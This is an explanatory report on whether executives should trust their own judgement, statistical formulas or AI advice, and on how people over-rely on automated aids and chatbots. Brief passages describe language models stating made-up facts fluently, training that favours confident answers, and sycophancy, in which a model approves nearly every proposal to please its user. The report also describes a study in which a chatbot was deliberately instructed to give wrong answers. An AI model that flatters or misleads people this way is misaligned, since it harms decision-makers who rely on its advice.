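| Method | Company A (231 people) | Company B, 1980s (195) | Company B, 1990s (421) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's overall rating | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| New random weights for each person | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Same random weights for everyone | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| Simple sum | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Best possible weights | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

The last row overstates the formula's accuracy, because the researchers fitted those weights to the same people they were predicting. At Company A the experts did nearly as well as the simple sum. At Company B they did about as well as someone who weighted the scores at random for each new candidate, although the experts may have had more information than the seven scores. All the correlations are low, so even with the best formula the companies would have appointed many poor managers.

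Yu and Kuncel use an equation, known as the lens model, that separates the reasons for a judge's accuracy:

accuracy = G × E × S + C × √((1 − E²)(1 − S²))

E is how predictable the outcome is from the recorded facts, S is how consistently the judge uses those facts, and G is how well the judge's weights match the right ones. C is the value of whatever else the judge knows. Suppose E is 0.5 and an executive weighs the facts perfectly on average, so G is 1, but S is only 0.6. Without any extra knowledge, the executive's accuracy is 0.3, against 0.5 for a formula with the right weights. To match the formula, the executive would need a C of about 0.29. Yu and Kuncel report that studies using this model usually find C to be very low.

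That average can hide cases where the extra knowledge is decisive. In Meehl's example, known as the "broken leg," a formula that predicts a person's habits should be overridden when we learn that the person has just broken a leg. Yu and Kuncel accept that such cases exist but think they are too rare to make up for the mistakes people make when they believe they have found one.

### Overconfidence at the top

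The best evidence suggests that executives are poorly calibrated, even though they rose by making good decisions. For *Managerial Miscalibration* (2013), Ben-David, Graham and Harvey asked US finance chiefs every quarter from 2001 to 2011 to forecast the next year's return on the S&P 500. Each gave a low figure that they thought the return had a one in ten chance of falling below, and a high figure it had a one in ten chance of exceeding. If they were well calibrated, the return would have landed between the two figures about 80% of the time. Over more than 13,300 forecasts it did so 36% of the time, and 59% in the calmest quarters.

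The 13,300 forecasts provide less evidence than their number suggests, because everyone who answered in a given quarter was predicting the same return, so one crash could make them all wrong at once. But the ranges were also far too narrow compared with past returns. They averaged 14.5 percentage points wide, while the middle 80% of past one-year returns covered 42.2 points. A finance chief who had given the historical range would have been much better calibrated. Only 5 to 8% of those invited answered each survey, so the respondents may not be typical.

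Ben-David and colleagues found that finance chiefs who were overconfident about the market were also overconfident about their own companies' projects. Their firms seemed to invest and borrow more, though the study does not conclude that overconfidence was the cause. Experience does not correct overconfidence quickly. In *The Persistence of Miscalibration*, Graham, Harvey and Payne found that finance chiefs widened their forecast ranges after a market return fell outside them, but not by enough.

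Malmendier and Tate (2007), in *Who Makes Acquisitions?*, used chief executives' personal stock options to measure overconfidence. Most chief executives hold options to buy their company's shares at a fixed price. Their salary and reputation already depend on the company, so a cautious person would cash in the options early to spread the risk. Malmendier and Tate classified chief executives as overconfident if they kept their options until they were about to expire, even when they could have cashed them in earlier at a large profit. In 394 large US firms between 1980 and 1994, the odds of making an acquisition were 65% higher under an overconfident chief executive. For example, if another chief executive had a 10% chance of making an acquisition in a given year, an overconfident one would have a 15 to 16% chance.

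Investors also reacted worse to the overconfident group's deals. Over the three days around the announcement, the buyer's share price fell by an average of 0.9% under overconfident chief executives and 0.12% under others. For a company worth 10 billion, those are losses of 90 million and 12 million.

Malmendier and Tate don't think these chief executives held their options because they knew something good about the company, since the executives typically lost money by waiting. A taste for risk doesn't explain it well either, because the same people preferred to pay for acquisitions with cash. However, the share price reaction is only investors' guess about a deal, and chief executives were not assigned to companies at random.

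A valuation model may not protect a company from a confident chief executive who wants a merger, because the chief executive can pressure the people who estimate the savings from combining the two businesses. The advantage that Meehl and Dawes found for formulas depends on people setting the inputs without a preferred result in mind.

### When experienced judgement deserves trust

Gary Klein spent much of his career studying people whose intuition works. He found that fire commanders usually considered only one course of action. They recognised the kind of fire, thought of a response, imagined carrying it out, and changed it if they foresaw a problem. Klein worked for several years with Daniel Kahneman, who was known for showing how intuition fails. They expected to disagree, but they agreed on two conditions under which a professional's intuition deserves trust.

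The first condition is an environment regular enough to contain reliable signs of what will happen next. A burning building shows warning signs before it collapses, but public information is little help in predicting which share will rise, because the price already reflects that information. The second condition is enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn those signs. An environment can meet the first condition and still be uncertain. Kahneman and Klein count warfare and poker as examples, and even a good poker player loses some hands.

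An executive's certainty gives the board almost no evidence that a decision is right. People feel confident when the information they have fits together into a coherent story, even if there is little of it.

Here is roughly how some common decisions fare against the two conditions:

| Decision | Is the environment regular? | Is there practice with feedback? |
|---|---|---|
| Setting prices in a familiar market | Mostly | Yes, within weeks |
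| Tactical command in battle | Partly | Through exercises, less often in war |
| Appointing a senior manager | Weakly | Slow, and nobody sees how rejected candidates would have done |
| Buying a large company | Weakly | Two or three cases in a career |
| Betting on a country's politics in ten years | Hardly at all | Almost none |

The same person can be expert at some parts of a job and not at others. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the norm. Auditors, for instance, can be expert on accounts receivable but much weaker at spotting signs of fraud. A chief executive who ran factories superbly for twenty years has earned some trust on decisions about factories, but it is hard for either the executive or the board to see how far that trust should extend.

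Leaders can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who accurately predicted which patients would develop typhoid because he was infecting them when he examined their tongues with unwashed hands. Similarly, if a chief executive gives a favourite the best staff and the biggest budget, that person's success is little evidence that the chief executive chose well.

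Kahneman and Klein agree on the principles but, according to McKinsey's *Make better decisions*, disagree about how to apply them to business strategy. Under the conditions they both accept, Kahneman, the more sceptical of the two, seems to have the better case for the largest decisions. But strategy includes many kinds of decisions, and a leader who has spent decades in one industry may well recognise a price war or a failing partnership early.

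### Models also need something to learn from

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues that simple rules of thumb can beat complex models, especially when there is little data and the future may not resemble the past. *Homo Heuristicus* (2009), his paper with Henry Brighton, bases this argument on a standard result in statistics. A model's average squared error on new cases is the sum of its squared bias, its variance, and noise that no model can remove. Bias is error from being too simple to fit the real pattern, and variance is error from fitting accidents of the particular data the model learned from. A complex model has less bias, but with little data its variance can be much larger, so a rule that ignores most of the information may predict better.

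One of his examples is a rule that managers already used to identify active customers, which counted anyone who had not bought for nine months as gone. Researchers compared it with a sophisticated statistical model of buying behaviour. The rule classified 83% of an apparel retailer's customers correctly, against 75% for the model, and 77% of an airline's, against 74%. At an online music shop, with a six-month cut-off, both classified 77% correctly.

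The managers' rule beat the complex model, but it is also a formula, applied the same way to every customer. Its success suggests that managers' experience can be a good source of rules, but it doesn't support judging each customer by feel. Gigerenzer and Dawes agree more here than their reputations suggest. Dawes reports that a formula needs 15 or 20 past cases for each factor before statistically estimated weights do better than equal ones. To estimate weights for six factors in an acquisition, a company would need about 100 past acquisitions, and most have made far fewer.

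The scarcity of cases that keeps a leader from developing good intuition also weakens the model. Kahneman and Klein list what an algorithm requires: the right variables, an outcome someone can measure reliably, a body of similar cases, a benefit that justifies the cost, and conditions that will not soon change. Bank lending meets all of these requirements, but a merger between two airlines during a fuel crisis meets hardly any. Neither leaders nor models have an advantage when outcomes are completely unpredictable, but models do better when outcomes are partly predictable because they gain a little accuracy by using weak signs every time.

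Cases from other companies help if they are similar enough to the current decision. An analyst can study how several hundred other companies' acquisitions turned out, and a language model has been trained on accounts of many more. A chief executive can then reasonably question whether those cases resemble the current one, which is a better question than whether to trust the model.

### Why people reject models, and why they follow them

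Dawes met resistance to formulas long before that resistance had a name. A veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor stopped using a diagnostic formula that no known clinician could beat, because it made obvious errors. A dean dismissed the difference between a formula's correlation of about 0.4 and the admissions committee's 0.2, telling Dawes that "Twice nothing is nothing." The dean assumed that a better method must exist, but nobody had found one.

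Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey studied this reaction in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). In several of their experiments, people could earn money for accurately predicting how well business students would do, based on the students' applications. Some first saw a statistical model's forecasts and how they turned out. Participants then chose whether their pay would depend on the model's forecasts or a human's. Those who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it do better than the human. They seem to have lost confidence in the model more quickly than in the person after similar mistakes.

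In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found that people relied more on the same advice when they believed it came from an algorithm than when they believed it came from other people. Participants made an estimate, received advice, and could then revise their estimate. The tasks included guessing a person's weight from a photograph and forecasting the popularity of songs. The researchers measured reliance by how far people moved toward the advice. For example, someone who first estimated 100, received advice of 200 and revised to 130 had moved 30% of the way.

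The two sets of results fit together fairly well, since Logg and colleagues' participants had not seen the algorithm fail, while the aversion in the 2015 experiments appeared after people had seen an algorithm make mistakes. Logg and colleagues also found that the preference for algorithms weakened when the alternative to the algorithm's estimate was the participant's own rather than another person's. It was also weaker among people with expertise. National security professionals who made forecasts for a living gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, which made their forecasts less accurate.

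If these patterns carry over, the same executive could trust one model too little and another too much. A retail chief with thirty years' experience who remembers the season when the demand model was badly wrong will probably discount it too much. The same person may accept a chatbot's answer about an unfamiliar country's tax law without question, having never seen it get tax law wrong.

### Does a person plus a model beat both?

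Companies usually hope to avoid choosing between models and experienced leaders by giving the model's advice to a leader who makes the final decision. This improves on the model alone only if the leader corrects more errors than they introduce by rejecting good advice. Suppose a model is right in 90 of 100 yes-or-no decisions. A manager who catches half of its ten errors gains five correct decisions, but if she also overrules one in ten of its right answers, she loses nine, and the final total is 86. To do better than the model, she would have to reject fewer than one in eighteen of its good recommendations.

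*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), a meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, covers 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination did worse than the better of the two in decision tasks and better in content-creation tasks, though only a small share of the results came from content creation. Adding AI tended to help when the person was better than the AI, but adding a person tended to hurt when the AI was better.

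Comparing a combination of person and model with the better of the two alone is a demanding test, because researchers identified the better one after seeing the results. A board does not usually know in advance whether its model or its chief executive forecasts better, so a combination slightly worse than the best may still be a sensible choice. The AI systems in those experiments were also much weaker than current ones.

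Newer experiments with language models have mostly followed the same pattern. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors difficult cases to diagnose and let half of them use GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. The doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored about 16 percentage points more than the doctors without it. The group's 2025 follow-up, on choosing what to do for a patient after the diagnosis, is closer to business management because several answers could be defensible. The doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without it, and about the same as GPT-4 alone.

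The most relevant test of business judgement so far is in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, a 2026 paper in which language models, 346 experienced managers and three trained investors ranked 30 technology projects that were still raising money on Kickstarter. The best model's ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with the final amounts raised, while the human evaluators' correlations ranged from 0.04 to 0.45. Combining the people with the models did not beat the best model. The sample was small, the best model could be identified only afterwards, and crowdfunding, unlike an acquisition, gives a clear result within weeks. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that business experience is enough to outdo a model on a question about markets.

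Human judgment can improve accuracy when a fixed rule combines it with models' answers. Nikolas Zöller and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collectives Most Accurately Diagnose Clinical Vignettes*, used a fixed rule to pool the diagnoses of doctors and five language models on more than 2,000 cases, so no doctor decided which of the models' answers to overrule. The mixed groups were more accurate than groups of only doctors or only models, largely because doctors and models made different mistakes.

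## Why do people follow a wrong model, and how is overreliance measured?

People who review a model's advice miss many of its errors, even when they have evidence that the advice is wrong. Psychologists have proposed several reasons, and most apply to executives reading a board paper as well as to pilots in a cockpit. It is harder to tell whether a particular person relies on a model too much, and the simplest measures can give the wrong answer.

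### Flying with and without an aid

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) tested whether people miss more with an automated aid than without one. Eighty students did a simulated flight task, half with the aid and half with only the gauges and the map.

Skitka reports that students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it did not prompt them about (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions (65%), although the gauges and map showed that the instructions were wrong. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one student followed none.

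The aid still helped overall. This table gives the average number of correct responses in each group:

| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 on which it gave no prompt | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 on which it gave a wrong instruction | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Skitka does not report the unaided group's score on the wrong-instruction events, but subtracting the other rows from the total gives about 6. Users of the aid gained about 11 correct responses and lost about 6. In the abstract of the 1999 paper, Skitka and colleagues write that the unaided students did better, which is true of the 12 events on which the aid failed but not of all 100.

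The aid failed on 12% of events. If the students had behaved the same way with a worse aid, it would have stopped being useful once it failed on about a fifth of events. This calculation counts every event equally, which is reasonable for a training exercise but not for a company. A finance team can lose far more from one wrong valuation than it gains from slightly more accurate forecasts over dozens of months.

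The students followed two thirds of the aid's wrong instructions even though they underrated it. On average they guessed that it was right about 81% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. A board that doubts its model may therefore be no less likely to follow its errors than a board that trusts it.

### Attention and ready-made answers

In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey explained both omission and commission errors in terms of attention. They concluded that complacency, meaning monitoring an aid less closely than one should, appears mainly when other tasks compete for a person's attention. People whose only job is to watch an automated system catch most of its failures, but they catch far fewer when they also have to steer or manage fuel. Experts are affected too, and simple practice does not solve the problem. Some people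 look at the evidence that contradicts an aid without taking it in.

Directors nearly always have competing tasks. For example, an acquisition paper may be one of twelve items on the agenda. However, it isn't clear whether people who rely on an aid use the attention it frees for their other tasks. Skitka's students also had to keep a symbol centred on a moving target. If the aid had freed attention for this, the aided students should have done it better than the unaided ones, but she found no significant difference, and both groups reported the same effort.

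A ready-made answer also removes the reason to look for evidence. A pilot who sees the message "engine fire" already has a diagnosis and does not have to work one out from an odd temperature reading. Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which pilots received a false engine-fire message. Almost all of them shut down an engine, although the researchers had reminded them during preparation of five other signs of fire they could check. Yet the same pilots later wrote on a questionnaire that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

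Skitka told Aviation Today that people may also defer to a computer as an authority, partly because they think it is smarter than they are. Chatbots probably strengthen this tendency. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that users mistake polished writing for reliable content, since a language model can state a made-up fact as smoothly as a true one. Training may make this worse, because developers train models on people's ratings of answers, and raters often prefer confident answers whether or not they are right. Unlike a traditional forecasting model, which gives only a number, a chatbot also gives reasons, so the reader may feel that somebody has already checked the answer.

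### Effort and shared responsibility

One reason people follow a wrong model is that checking it takes effort. Skitka and her colleagues wrote that "most people will take the road of least cognitive effort." The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes a trial with 2,784 participants, who corrected an AI system's errors less often when doing so took extra work.

Skipping a check on a model can be sensible. A check is worth making if it costs less than the loss it would prevent, multiplied by the chance that the model is wrong and the chance that the check would reveal the error. Suppose a valuation model has a 5% chance of being badly wrong, a second team would notice 60% of the time, and the mistake would cost 50 million. The check is then worth up to 1.5 million. A clerk who handles thousands of small alerts can reasonably let many through, but a leader making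 a decision of this size can seldom justify skipping the check. However, the person who does the checking bears the effort, while the company bears most of the loss from a mistake.

Explanations can increase overreliance on AI, but they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with solving the task alone. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on how AI models use software-testing tools, summarises the earlier experiments with people that found this. A page of reasons for entering a market is therefore less useful to a director than one claim the director can check, such as the name of a customer who has agreed to buy.

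People may also feel that the aid shares responsibility for the result. Students who agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" made more omission errors (correlation 0.44) and more commission errors (correlation 0.66). This evidence is only suggestive, because the students answered the questionnaire after the flights, and some may have been explaining mistakes they already knew about.

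A second experiment tested whether having another person present would reduce errors. Skitka compared 48 students who worked alone with 48 pairs. In each pair, the second student shared responsibility for watching the instruments but also had to solve multiplication problems. The pairs made about as many omission and commission errors as the students working alone. Social loafing, the tendency to try less hard in a group, could explain this result, though the multiplication may also have taken up the second student's attention.

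*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) points out that a user can keep approving an AI system's actions while paying only superficial attention to the details. Similarly, if six executives sign a paper and each assumes that another has examined its forecast, the forecast may go unchecked.

### Why a better model can let more errors through

People have less reason to check an aid that has usually been right. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed experiments in which people caught fewer failures when an aid's reliability was constant than when it varied. They also found that people tend to be worse at catching the failures of very reliable aids.

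Suppose a forecasting model is wrong in 10 of 100 cases and the manager who reviews it catches half of the errors, so 5 get through. The company then buys a better model that is wrong in only 6 cases. The manager, having seen few mistakes, checks less and catches only one error in ten, so an average of 5.4 get through, slightly more than before. The better model lets more errors through only if the manager's catch rate falls below one in six. With a smaller decline, fewer errors would get through, but each error would still be more likely to do so than before.

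Ibrahim and colleagues add that a more capable system's mistakes may be harder to detect because they look more convincing. A leader's own experience with a model can also mislead. The model may have forecast quarterly sales well in established markets, but that record gives little information about how well it will assess a merger in a new one.

### A chatbot that is deliberately wrong

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, studied how people use a chatbot that is sometimes wrong. Across three main experiments and a small online replication, 1,372 participants answered seven short reasoning questions, each with an obvious but wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

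Participants with access to the chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, could consult it as much or as little as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others, chosen at random, with a short explanation each time. Participants could then enter any answer they wanted.

In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, 359 people answered questions in a university laboratory. The 121 without a chatbot got 45.8% right. The 238 with one got 71.0% right when the chatbot was correct, about 25 points higher, and 31.5% when it was wrong, about 14 points lower (15 in the paper's summary). These scores cover all the questions, though people with a chatbot opened it for only a little over half of them.

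Press reports of the study give two figures for how often people followed wrong answers, about 80% and about 73%. Both are correct, and both exclude people who had a chatbot but didn't consult it. In the first experiment, people who consulted the chatbot and received a wrong answer adopted it 79.8% of the time. They followed right answers 92.7% of the time, so they showed some ability to tell the two apart. Across all the experiments, people adopted the wrong answer 73.2% of the time, rejected it and got the question right 19.7% of the time, and rejected it but still got the question wrong 7.1% of the time.

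The chatbot also made people more confident. Those with access rated their confidence at 77% on average, against 65% for those without, although about half of its answers were wrong. Their confidence did not fall significantly as they received more wrong answers. In the third experiment, participants rated each answer separately and were about equally confident whether the chatbot had been right or wrong. A board therefore learns little about the quality of a chatbot's advice from the confidence of the executive who used it.

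### Time limits, money and feedback

The second experiment tested time pressure, which is common in executive decisions, by giving about half of its 485 participants 30 seconds per question. On a question answered without the chatbot, 33% of those with the time limit were correct, against 47% of those without it. Among people who used the chatbot at least twice, those with the time limit scored 71% when it was right and 12% when it was wrong. Rushed participants therefore did better with a correct chatbot than people who had more time but no chatbot, and did worse with a wrong one than if they had rushed without it.

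Time pressure did not clearly make people follow more of the chatbot's wrong answers. They followed 72% with a time limit and 75% without one. But people under time pressure were much less able to find the right answer themselves. Across the experiments, those who consulted the chatbot under time pressure and received a wrong answer ended up with the right one only 6% of the time.

In the third experiment, 238 of the 450 participants received 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each correct answer. They also learned after each question whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, against 20% in the group without money or feedback, and followed right answers slightly more often as well. The table shows accuracy over all questions:

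| Group | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, no money or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, money and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

Money and feedback helped participants, but did not reduce the harm from a wrong chatbot compared with having none. Participants scored about 12 points lower with the wrong chatbot than with no chatbot when they had no money or feedback, and 19 points lower when they had both. People who were trying harder did much better by themselves, so their scores had more room to fall. These differences are rough because the no-chatbot figures in the third experiment rest on one question per person. Shaw and Nave introduced the money and feedback together, so it isn't possible to tell which helped.

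Participants who said they trusted AI more followed more wrong answers, and those who scored higher on a short intelligence test followed fewer.

### Did people stop thinking?

Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" when people adopt an AI system's answer as their own with little scrutiny. They distinguish this from cognitive offloading, in which people hand over part of a task but keep control of the reasoning. Nave told Wharton Executive Education (2026) that someone using a calculator offloads the arithmetic, while someone who surrenders lets the AI make the decision without noticing.

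The experiments don't record how participants reasoned, though. Shaw and Nave counted everyone who followed a wrong answer as surrendering and everyone who rejected it and answered correctly as offloading. Someone who read the chatbot's explanation carefully and found it persuasive would therefore count as surrendering. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a system that is usually better can be rational, and participants had reason to expect a popular chatbot to solve a short puzzle. But a puzzle like the bat and ball takes only a few seconds to check. If the ball costs 10 cents, the bat costs $1.10 and the total is $1.20, not $1.10. People who did not do this sum ignored easily available evidence.

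As in these puzzles, the first answer that comes to mind on a strategy question may be attractive and wrong. For example, an executive may think that buying a growing company is a way to grow, and a fluent paper that agrees will feel like confirmation.

In other respects the puzzles are a poor guide to executive decisions. Executives can't check a market-entry plan with simple arithmetic, and they rarely get the immediate feedback that participants in the third experiment received. This could make their overreliance worse. But executives also have more time, more at stake, staff who disagree with them and years of knowledge about their industry. Shaw and Nave studied people over seven questions in one session, with a chatbot that was wrong far more often than a company would tolerate. Their results are good evidence that people often adopt a plausible wrong answer, but the 73% figure is weak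 evidence of how often a chief executive would do so.

### Four ways to measure reliance

The simplest measure is agreement, the share of decisions in which a person's final choice matches the advice. It counts people who would have made the same choice anyway. Researchers avoid this by asking for an answer first, then showing the advice, and then allowing a change. They can then calculate a switch rate:

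switch rate = times the person changed to the advice ÷ times the first answer differed from the advice

The switch rate does not reflect whether the advice was right. Suppose two managers each make 100 yes-or-no decisions, initially disagree with their model on 40 of them, and switch to its answer on 30 of those 40, a switch rate of 75%. The model was right in 30 of the first manager's disagreements, and she switched on exactly those 30. It was right in only 10 of the second manager's, and he switched on those 10 and on 20 others where he had been right to begin with. Her final answers on the 40 disagreements were all correct, while 20 of his were wrong.

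For estimates such as a sales forecast, researchers use the measure from the algorithm appreciation experiments, known as the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

A sales director who first expects to sell 40,000 units, sees a model's forecast of 60,000 and settles on 50,000 has given the model's advice a weight of 0.5. Whether that is too much depends on who is more accurate. If their errors are independent and neither tends to guess too high or too low, the best weight is a² ÷ (a² + b²), where a is the size of the director's typical error and b is the size of the model's. If her errors are usually twice as large as the model's, the best weight is 0.8 and the best estimate is 56,000, so she relied on the model too little. If the model's errors are usually twice as large as hers, the best weight is 0.2 and the best estimate is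 44,000, so she relied on it too much.

The most informative measures keep the two kinds of mistake apart:

rate of following wrong advice = wrong advice followed ÷ wrong advice received

rate of rejecting right advice = right advice rejected ÷ right advice received

The first manager never followed wrong advice and never rejected right advice. The second followed wrong advice in 20 of 30 cases and never rejected right advice. Researchers need both rates, because someone who ignored every recommendation would never follow wrong advice but would reject all the right advice.

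The rate at which people follow wrong advice does not show how much harm the advice did. Shaw and Nave's chatbot gave the same wrong answer that many people would have given unaided. In the first experiment, participants consulted the wrong chatbot on 53% of the questions, and access to it lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points over all questions. If it affected only those who consulted it, it lowered their accuracy by about 27 points (14.3 ÷ 0.528). On that assumption, the chatbot's wrong answer turned a right answer into a wrong one about a quarter of the time. People adopted it about 80% of the time, but many of them would have been wrong anyway.

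People tend to rely less on a model's advice if they commit to their own answer first, so an experiment that records a first answer may underestimate how much people rely on advice they see straight away.

Overreliance is harder to measure in conversations with chatbots. An executive may ask twenty questions about a possible acquisition, accept the chatbot's list of risks, reject its price and borrow its wording without ever forming a first answer of her own. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that a user's final view can then reflect the conversation in ways nobody can trace to a single recommendation. They suggest measuring how closely a user's final text matches the AI's draft, and planting errors to see whether users check. A company could plant a known mistake in a practice board paper.

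### An adviser who approves almost everything

The product launch example can show how much money overreliance costs, which reliance rates do not measure. The launch had a 30% chance of high demand, and it would gain 100 million if demand was high and lose 50 million if it was low. The shop trial approved 80% of the products that would sell well and 20% of those that would not, and following it was worth 17 million per product on average.

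Now replace the trial with an adviser, human or AI, who approves 80% of all proposals whether they are good or bad. This adviser has the same hit rate as the trial, but the false-alarm rate is also 80%. The expected result of following any adviser is:

value of following = p × h × gain − (1 − p) × f × loss

Here p is the probability of high demand, h is the hit rate and f is the false-alarm rate. For the new adviser, the value in millions is 0.3 × 0.8 × 100 − 0.7 × 0.8 × 50 = 24 − 28, a loss of 4 million. The firm would do better to ignore the adviser and stay out, which costs nothing. An approval from this adviser leaves the probability of high demand at 0.3, so 80% of the time the firm launches with no new information about demand. Launching every time would lose 5 million on average, and 80% of that is 4 million.

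With the hit rate at 80%, each 10-point increase in the false-alarm rate costs the firm 3.5 million. Following the adviser is profitable only if the false-alarm rate is below about 69% (24 ÷ 35). At that rate, an approval raises the probability of high demand to one third, the break-even level for launching.

People are more likely to advertise the adviser's hit rate, because successes are memorable. "It backed eight of our ten best products" sounds impressive, but it is true of both the shop trial and the useless adviser. Like the useless adviser, an AI model prone to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with its user, could have an excellent hit rate because it would approve nearly everything, including the good proposals.

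Leaders seldom know an adviser's false-alarm rate, which is the share of would-be failures it approves. Estimating it requires the adviser's verdicts on proposals that would have failed, but the failures a firm observes are mostly products that somebody approved. Even a good record may cover too few cases. If an adviser approved 5 of 10 known failures, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.8, and following the adviser would make money at the low end of that range and lose money at the high end. The firm could test an AI model on old proposals, but the model may have learned from its training data how those products turned out.

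Leaders can measure an adviser's overall approval rate without waiting for results. If 30% of proposals are good and the adviser approves 80% of all proposals, it approves at least 71% of the bad ones, even if it approves every good one. In the launch example, following such an adviser would be worthwhile only if the hit rate were above about 89%.

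## Do executives and officers over-rely on AI advice in experiments?

Most experiments on overreliance have used students or online volunteers. A few have used executives, managers or future army officers, and pollsters have asked thousands of leaders how much they trust AI. Leaders appear very trusting in the surveys, but the surveys don't measure whether that trust leads to mistakes. The experiments suggest that many executives prefer an AI adviser to a human one, but most of these experiments had no correct answer to compare the executives' answers with. The best evidence on officers comes from cadets, who followed wrong AI advice about half as often as civilians did.

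### What leaders tell pollsters

In August 2026 Charter, a workplace research and media company, surveyed 5,002 US office workers who use AI in their jobs. Peck reported in *Executives are more likely to trust AI over themselves* (2026) that 32.8% of the 503 executives said they trust AI more than their own judgement, as did 34.8% of the 1,547 managers but only 16.3% of the 2,952 workers who manage nobody. Charter's researchers wrote that executives hand off mental effort to AI "more than anyone", but on this question executives and managers differed by only two points, and a figure from 503 people can easily be off by four. The clear difference was between these two groups and the workers who manage nobody.

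Brian Elliott, who co-led the survey, thinks leaders trust AI more than other workers do partly because their work is different. In Batchelder's *Everyone worries Gen Z trusts AI too much* (2026), he says AI is great at the summaries and high-level answers that leaders mostly need, while other workers deal with specifics, where its gaps show. If so, some of the leaders' extra trust is deserved. But leaders may also trust AI more because they see fewer of its mistakes, since an error in a market summary can go unnoticed for a year, while a wrong spreadsheet formula may fail the same afternoon.

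In the same survey, 81% of executives said they always or usually fact-check AI output before using it, compared with 71% of workers. Yet executives were 3.3 times as likely as workers to use output they doubted. Elliott attributes this to executives being less afraid of losing their jobs over a mistake, which the survey did not test. Executives may also have more uses for doubtful figures, since a rough market estimate is good enough for an early conversation about strategy, while a payslip needs an exact amount.

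A British survey by the market research agency 3Gem covered 200 owners, chief executives and other business leaders in the second half of 2025. According to ITPro's *Swamped with decisions to make, managers turn to AI*, 62% said they used AI to make most of their decisions, and 46% said they relied on it more than on colleagues' advice. When AI disagreed with them, 70% said they second-guessed their own judgement. Wilkins, in *Study Finds That Execs Are Already Outsourcing Their Thinking to AI*, took these answers as a sign that executives are giving up thinking for themselves. He also reported that only 27% used AI for decisions about dismissing staff, so "most of their decisions" may not include many of the hardest ones.

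The trade news site CMOtech UK reported that Confluent, which sells data-streaming software, commissioned the survey. In Confluent's *Quick Thinking 2.0*, 59% of the same leaders said they still relied frequently on gut instinct, so at least a fifth must have claimed both habits. In the same report, 85% said they were looking to hire a "data streaming engineer". That is hard to believe of British business leaders in general, and it suggests that the sample or the questions suited the sponsor.

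None of these figures measures error. Peck points out that the Charter survey recorded what executives said about their trust, not whether they followed AI advice on consequential decisions. Even a complete record of their choices would reveal errors only if someone also knew which advice was good.

The third of executives who trust AI over their own judgement will do better than the rest if it answers their questions more accurately than they would. A news story about the survey would present them as the problem, which is fair only if AI is less accurate. The survey answers could be identical whether AI is more or less accurate. Similarly, the British leaders who think again when AI disagrees with them may be doing what careful people do when any competent adviser disagrees.

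### Advice on an investment

Experiments on advice usually follow what Ibrahim and colleagues call the judge-advisor framework, in which a "judge" receives advice from an "advisor" and decides how to use it. Keding and Meissner (2021), in *Managerial overreliance on AI-augmented decision-making processes*, used this design with 150 senior executives, who considered a hypothetical investment in research and development and received advice from an AI system or a person. AI advice influenced the executives' choices more than human advice did, and they thought the resulting decision was better.

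Keding and Meissner traced the difference to two beliefs. The executives trusted the AI system more than the human adviser, and they thought a decision process that included AI was more structured. The second belief matters for boards because directors often can't judge a proposal's substance, so they ask whether the process was sound. An AI analysis in the file may look like proof that it was.

The study's title calls this overreliance, but the investment was hypothetical, so nobody can say whether the AI's advice deserved the extra weight. If AI systems give better advice on research budgets than human advisers, the executives' preference was reasonable. Their opinion that the decision was better doesn't show that it was, just as managers' satisfaction with decision analysis doesn't show that it improves their decisions.

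Executives may also be less keen on AI advice when their own budget is at stake. The American Marketing Association's *When consumers prefer human advice over AI and what policymakers should know* describes a meta-analysis in which people who had to decide whether to follow advice generally preferred it from humans, while those who only evaluated advice thought AI advice just as valid. People were also more open to AI advice when the stakes were low or the situation felt distant. Keding and Meissner's executives fall between the two groups, since they made a choice but spent no money. The meta-analysis covered consumers, and an executive spending the company's money may feel differently from someone choosing a health plan.

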